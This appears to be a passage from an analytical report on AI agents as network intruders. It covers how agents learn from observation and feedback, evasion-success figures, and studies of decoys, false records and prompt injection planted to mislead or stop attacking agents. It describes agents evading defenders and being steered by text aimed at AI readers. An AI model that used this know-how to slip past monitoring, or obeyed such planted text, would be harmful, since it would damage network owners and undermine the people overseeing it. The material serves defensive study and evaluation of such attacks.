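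That person could acquire local judgment by staying, and part of what makes this slow has nothing to do with how anyone learns. Suppose a company runs a certain process at irregular times, with a one-in-thirty chance on any given day. An intruder who wants to know about it has to be watching when it runs. The chance of seeing it at least once in n days is

1 − (29/30)ⁿ

which first reaches 95% when n is 89. The table compares this with the lengths of stay that Mandiant reported for 2025.

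| Days of watching | Chance of seeing the process |
|---|---|
| 7 (median when intruders revealed themselves) | 21% |
| 14 (median for all intrusions) | 38% |
| 89 | 95% |
| 122 (median for espionage) | 98% |

An intruder needs 141 days for the same 95% chance of seeing the process twice, which is about the minimum for calling it a habit. These figures apply equally to a person, a frozen-weight model and a model that updates its weights every night, because none of them can learn from the process until it runs. The intruder lacks information, and continual learning wouldn't supply it.

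Records can shorten the wait. If the process leaves an entry in a log that the company keeps for the standard 90 days, a newcomer has a 95% chance of finding one on the first day. The intruder has to wait the full time only for things that leave no record it can reach. An agent may be better suited to waiting than a person, since it can check every few minutes for three months without getting bored. But each check gives the defenders another chance to notice it, and a person who waited would run a similar risk.

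After gathering observations, the intruder still has to interpret them, and people are not always good at this. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared professionals' judgments with simple formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies and the professionals in eight, with no real difference in the other 65. Formulas have the advantage when there are many weak cues, because they weigh each cue the same way every time.

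Deciding what counts as a normal login is a problem of this sort. An agent doesn't need a feel for normal logins if it can write a short program that counts when each account is active. But the count would show only what is common on the network. Defenders may ignore some rare events and investigate some common ones, and an intruder could learn which ones only by seeing how the defenders react.

### Learning from feedback without changing weights

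The fixed weights could still matter if models make worse use of repeated feedback than people do. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* with a game. There are four buttons, and each press shows red or green. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. After two to 15 presses, the player has to name the odd one out. In some rounds, certain buttons are unavailable.

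A perfect player would succeed 67.8% of the time and a guesser 25%. People and the best model, GPT-5 mini, both averaged about 61%. Several models drew conclusions from what they had seen at least as well as people did, provided they could reason at length before answering. But every model was worse than people at choosing which button to press next. Long reasoning reduced the losses from bad conclusions by 10.9 percentage points on average, but reduced those from bad button choices by only 3.0.

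This result is discouraging for an agent that must decide for itself what to examine. *When Do We Need LLMs?* (2026) cites other experiments, from 2025, in which models explored too little, stuck with options that had come up often or looked good early, and failed to act on what they already knew. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports that the ordinary meaning of an option's name biases the model's choice. An agent with this bias might keep returning to a server called "finance" long after it should have concluded that nothing was there.

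All of this evidence has weaknesses. The game lasts at most 15 presses, whereas local judgment may take months of observation to develop. The best model tested on the game is now several generations old, and newer models have done much better on a harder test of the same ability.

That test comes from AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended research problems, such as choosing the data for training a language model. The model being tested designed an experiment, a separate coding agent ran it and reported the result, and the model then designed the next one. Its weights stayed fixed, so it could learn from the results only through its context. Twenty-four human experts also worked on the problems through the same coding agent, and the best human attempt at each problem served as the standard.

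Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, so it needed less than half the computing time to reach a comparable score. The uncertainty is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times, but the model was more efficient even at the low end. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Newer models also keep learning for longer. With Claude Fable 5.1, 43% of runs were still improving after 30 of the 40 hours of computing time, compared with 21% for GPT-5.

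Choosing experiments is a lot like exploring a network, since in both the agent picks a test, interprets the result and decides what to try next. TasteVal is therefore good evidence that a model with frozen weights can have excellent judgment about what to try, and can improve on its first ideas as results come in.

The experts were still better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied by chance and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. An intruder's agent with the same fault might try a risky action once, see no reaction, and conclude that the action was safe.

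TasteVal also meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions unusually well, because the model gets a clear score after each experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scores on four of the problems, the efficiency of an older model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. The drop could be chance, since there were only four problems, and the experts always had scores to work with. But if the drop is real, models may lose much of their advantage where feedback is poor. For an intruder, feedback is especially poor on what the defenders have noticed.

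### Evading detection

Irregular's September 2026 assessment of GPT-6 Astra has the most direct figures on this. Astra succeeded in every simulated network attack, and its average success rate on long attacks with several stages was 59%, up from 27% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its success rate at evasion rose only from 51% to 52%, so whatever made it better at the rest of an intrusion did little to help it stay hidden.

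Kahneman and Klein would call this fractionated expertise, meaning skill at some parts of a job and not at others, and they consider it normal among professionals. It may arise here because training gives immediate feedback on whether an attack worked, but a model can learn to hide only if its practice networks have realistic defenders. OpenAI may also have chosen not to train the ability to hide.

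The score can't show much about local judgment, because Irregular doesn't describe the evasion tasks. If the tasks involved hiding a program from standard security software, they measured general skill. By contrast, the red teams that Happe and Cito describe study how a company works, then plan attacks that look like its usual traffic. Irregular also gives no human score for comparison, so a skilled person might do better or worse than 52%.

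The sample is also small, with only 22 tasks across the network, software-flaw and evasion tests. Astra solved 20 of them at least once. It succeeded every time on the network and software-flaw tasks, so the two it never solved must have been evasion tasks. With so few tasks, a one-point difference between the models is not meaningful, and the tests could have missed even a moderate improvement.

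If 52% were a fair estimate for real networks, it would matter far more to some intruders than to others. Assuming the steps were independent, a spy who had to stay hidden through ten risky steps would succeed about once in 700 tries, while an extortionist who had to get through only two would succeed more than a quarter of the time.

Irregular's hardest challenges use real, current products with no planted flaw. That may be why Astra failed against Irregular's fully hardened targets but solved AISI's Zero Energy range. A model that can't break a single well-made product may still find a way through a network of many products. The Zero Energy result doesn't make the evasion score less worrying for an attacker, because nobody was monitoring that range.

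A better test of local judgment would need simulated staff with their own habits and defenders who react to what they see. The agent would study several weeks of the network's activity and then predict which of a set of actions the defenders would let pass. Human intruders would take the same test with the same few weeks of experience, because comparing the agent with the company's own administrators would only show that newcomers know less than people who work there.

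## False and outdated information

An agent can find the right file, understand it and still be wrong about the network because the file is wrong. Under Premise 2, most target knowledge sits in records an intruder can read, but those records help the intruder only as far as they are true. Some contain accidental errors, and defenders now falsify others.

Suppose a company's internal wiki lists server B as the location of its backups, but the page is stale because the company moved them to server D two years ago. The disaster plan and the guide for new administrators also name server B, because their writers copied the wiki. The security team has left a decoy on server B, a password that opens nothing and raises an alarm when anyone tries it. (Defenders call a decoy machine a honeypot, and a smaller decoy such as a fake password a canary.) A memo in a shared folder, written for any AI agent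 that finds it, warns that server D is a trap.

| False record | Effect on the agent's picture | What a check on the live system does |
|---|---|---|
| Stale document | Something that used to be true looks current | Reveals the error, if there is a system to query |
| Copied error | One mistake looks like several confirmations | Reveals the error, which comparing the copies would not |
| Decoy | Something worthless looks valuable | May reveal the decoy, but alerts the defenders |
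| Text aimed at an AI reader | A real target looks dangerous, or a false lead looks promising | Would often reveal the truth, but the text may put the agent off checking |

### Old pages and copied mistakes

Stale documents are a fairly small problem for layout, accounts and software, because an agent can query the live systems. An agent that queries the backup program for where it last saved a file gets the current location, even if the wiki is out of date. That one query is also better evidence than the wiki, the plan and the guide combined, since the plan and the guide only repeat the wiki.

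Out-of-date records can even help an intruder, for example if an old list of contractors names someone whose account nobody closed.

Facts about people are harder to check because there is often no system to query. If an old procedure names the wrong manager as the payment approver, the agent may discover the error only by sending that manager a request, which could reveal the intrusion.

A failed check can also be hard to interpret. When a password from an old file doesn't work, someone may have changed it, the agent may have used it on the wrong machine, or a security program may have blocked the attempt. An agent that picks the wrong explanation may discard an accurate record. The ranges on which agents have done best contain few old documents, so those results are weak evidence of how often agents would make this mistake on a real network.

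### Professional testers among decoys

The Tularosa study tested how decoys affect skilled people. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analysed the results of 123 professional testers, who each spent a day exploring a copy of the same simulated network. Every copy had 50 real machines. About half of the testers also faced 50 decoys, which answered scans almost as real machines would but could not be broken into. The researchers told some testers in each half, but not the others, that there might be deception on the network.

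Testers who faced decoys aimed 52% of their commands that contained a machine's address at a decoy. They targeted about 23 real machines on average, compared with 32 for testers without decoys. Six of them stole valuable files, compared with 13 of the others, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance. Every tester who faced decoys set off a decoy's alarm before reporting a successful attack on a real machine.

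Warned testers touched their first decoy sooner than unwarned testers, after about 12 minutes compared with 21, apparently because some went looking for the deception. Fewer of them tried to log in to a decoy, but they also made the least progress against the real machines. Only one tester correctly identified any decoys, and that tester also mistook several real machines for fakes. The tester wrote, "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot".

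Testers who had not been warned more often kept repeating attacks that could not work. In pilot studies, unwarned participants had doubted their tools and their own skill before they doubted the network. Attacks on real machines also fail for many ordinary reasons, so these testers, like an agent with an old password, had difficulty telling why an attack had failed.

The testers were experienced people whose brains could learn all day, so models with fixed weights are not the only intruders that a network can mislead. The decoys were simple, and better ones might have worked better. But the study may overstate their effect, because more than half of the testers said that a typical job takes them at least a week, and a day may have been too short for them to become suspicious.

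### Decoys and AI agents

In written tests, models take bait more readily than people. The security company Horizon3.ai showed 21 models 174 snapshots of computer systems, such as file listings and web server replies, and asked them to mark the lines that looked worth attacking and those that looked like traps. According to its report *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), the models chose to attack planted bait 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for 47 human testers in an earlier study. Even when a model identified a trap in its written reasoning, it usually marked the trap for attack.

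Marking a line carries no penalty, though. The models also found 78% of the real weaknesses, while the people found 44%, so the models may have marked more of everything. The security blogger hrbrmstr (2026) points out in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* that each model answered in a single turn without tools or memory. An agent in the middle of an attack might behave differently.

In the test, decoys reduced people's attention to real weaknesses by 22%. They did not clearly reduce the models' attention, as the models tended to target both the decoys and the real weaknesses. If that holds for working agents, decoys are more useful for detecting intruders than for diverting them.

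Tests with working agents support using decoys as an alarm. Tracebit, a company that sells decoys, let ten models attack a cloud account that contained some. Brucato (2026) reports in *Webinar* that in 95.9% of the runs that compromised the account, a decoy gave warning before the attack succeeded, typically eight minutes before the agent's first critical action. That is enough time for an automatic response, but probably not for a person who has to be woken up.

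In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested detection and prevention separately, using a small model and a practice server that leaked a key to protected records. The model stole the records in all 20 sessions with the leak open and in none of the 20 with it closed. In a third set of 20, Ghifiardi replaced the leaked key with a fake one. This added no protection beyond closing the leak, but the fake key identified the intruder in 19 sessions. In an earlier trial, another small model had gone straight to the real leak, ignoring the decoys placed beside it.

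In Ghifiardi's tests, a fake key also misled a legitimate AI agent, which already had the correct key but found the fake one, used it instead, and lost its access. Defenders value decoys because honest users have no reason to touch them, but that may become less true as companies give their own agents more work.

### Text written for an AI reader

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini et al., 2024) describes Mantis, a defence that hides instructions in decoys to derail an attacking agent. Mantis relies on prompt injection, in which text that a model encounters while working is disguised as an instruction to it. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that developers increasingly train models to resist such text, so the method may become less effective.

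False statements may last longer as a defence than planted instructions because they give the agent no orders. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) tested false notes, logs and settings planted where agents built on 2024 models would read them. A single planted item had its intended effect between 55% and 68% of the time, depending on the model. An agent running on GPT-4o broke into most of the easier practice machines when nothing was planted, but failed in all 33 attempts when each of the 11 machines held ten planted items. Adding explicit instructions to the false statements generally made them less effective, because models noticed the manipulation.

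Ayzenshteyn and colleagues also tried to make the agent harder to fool. Giving it examples of the traps barely helped. Standing instructions to avoid the traps cut their success rate from 84% to 1%, but the agent then also rejected 94% of the harmless material and, like the tester who saw honeypots everywhere, could not get much done.

More recent models often recover from false leads but lose time. In *AgentLSD*, Golinelli, Drago and colleagues (2026) added misleading hints, fake pages and false confirmations to web hacking puzzles, leaving the real solutions unchanged. Over 3,061 trials, agents that still solved a puzzle typically needed about 20 extra turns, compared with the 10 to 30 turns a solution usually took without the traps. The effect on success varied greatly. GPT-OSS 120B solved roughly half to two thirds fewer puzzles when the traps drew agents towards a false goal or a tempting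 page, while Gemma-4 31B solved almost as many as before.

The agents could have rejected each false cue by testing it against direct evidence, and a checking service told them whether their answers were right. An intruder has no such service and may never learn that a stolen file was fake.

Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) describes a fake security report, similar to the memo about server D, that labelled real targets as decoys. Four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Cyber and three Chinese models, reached at least one objective in 39 of 40 runs without the report and in 2 of 40 with it. Some accepted the warning and stopped early, leaving targets they could have attacked.

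These agents would have done better if they had read less. To find out that the report was false, they would have had to touch one of the supposed decoys, which a careful intruder avoids. This is a more serious problem for the reply than a stale wiki page, because the agents' general skill at avoiding alarms worked against them.

Other planted text stops the model instead of misinforming it. Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) reports a test of decoys containing text on subjects that models refuse to engage with because of their safety training. Across five models and 152 runs, the share of attacks that gained full administrator access fell from 57% to 5%. This protection depends on the model refusing, and Tracebit had not tested models with their refusals removed.

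Defenders can also make the live system give false answers. *AgentTrap* (2026) presents a honeypot that adapts its replies to what the agent has done. An agent can normally detect a stale document by comparing it with the live system, but this comparison is much less useful when the same defender controls both and has made them consistent.

### Reading more and staying longer

The more an agent reads, the more planted material it is likely to encounter. The best-balanced agent that Ayzenshteyn and colleagues built combined several ways of detecting traps, but each trap still worked on it 14% of the time. If the traps worked independently, an agent that encountered ten would have a 78% chance of falling for at least one. A single successful trap need not end an intrusion, but it may if it also alerts the defenders.

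An agent that reads widely can also compare more information to spot decoys. Tracebit, which has a commercial interest in decoys working, concedes that an AI can weigh far more data than a person when judging whether something is a decoy. *Say Shibboleth* cites an agent that identified freely available honeypots in 97% of cases when given suitable instructions, up from 19% without them. A standard decoy, left unchanged, is therefore unlikely to fool every agent.

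Comparing sources is probably most effective against accidental errors, because nobody has made the sources agree. If the wiki names server B but the backup program's log records server D, an agent that reads both has a reason to look again, while a person in a hurry might read only the wiki.

Newer models seem harder to fool, though not by as much as their other abilities might suggest. In Horizon3.ai's test, Claude Opus 4.6 chose to attack 92% of the bait, Opus 4.7 77% and Opus 4.8 73%. Opus 4.8's rate is still about twice the human rate. Some much weaker models chose to attack less of it than any of these, so resistance doesn't depend on ability alone.

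In Tracebit's October tests, which covered seven models and 773 runs, OpenAI's Astra reached an objective in eight of ten runs against nine kinds of trap at once. The other six models did so in five of 60. The traps still lengthened Astra's average run from nine minutes to 81 and reduced the average number of objectives it completed from 2.4 to 1.1. Nobody was trying to remove Astra during that extra hour, but on a monitored network a defender might have. Tracebit expects its research to end up in models' training data before long, so traps that work today may need regular replacement.

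Months of experience on a network should give a human intruder some protection from decoys, because the intruder learns which records have proved reliable and has less need to explore. But gaining that experience requires exploring first. Every Tularosa tester who faced decoys set one off before reporting a first success, so a defender who acted on those alarms could have removed all of these testers on the first day. *Exploratory Data Analysis of Defensive Cyber Deception Experimentation*, a dissertation on the study's network traffic, suggests that the decoys' effect lasts, but the exercise was too short to show whether it would survive months of experience.

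An intruder's knowledge of a network also goes out of date. Volt Typhoon's members returned to their victims for new copies of the password database, presumably because the old ones were no longer accurate. An AI agent's saved notes go out of date too, and may also contain findings that the agent invented.

Letting the agent update its weights would not solve this. An agent that trained each night on what it had read would also train on the wiki page and the memo about server D. Removing false information from a model's weights is also much harder than deleting a false line from a file of notes.
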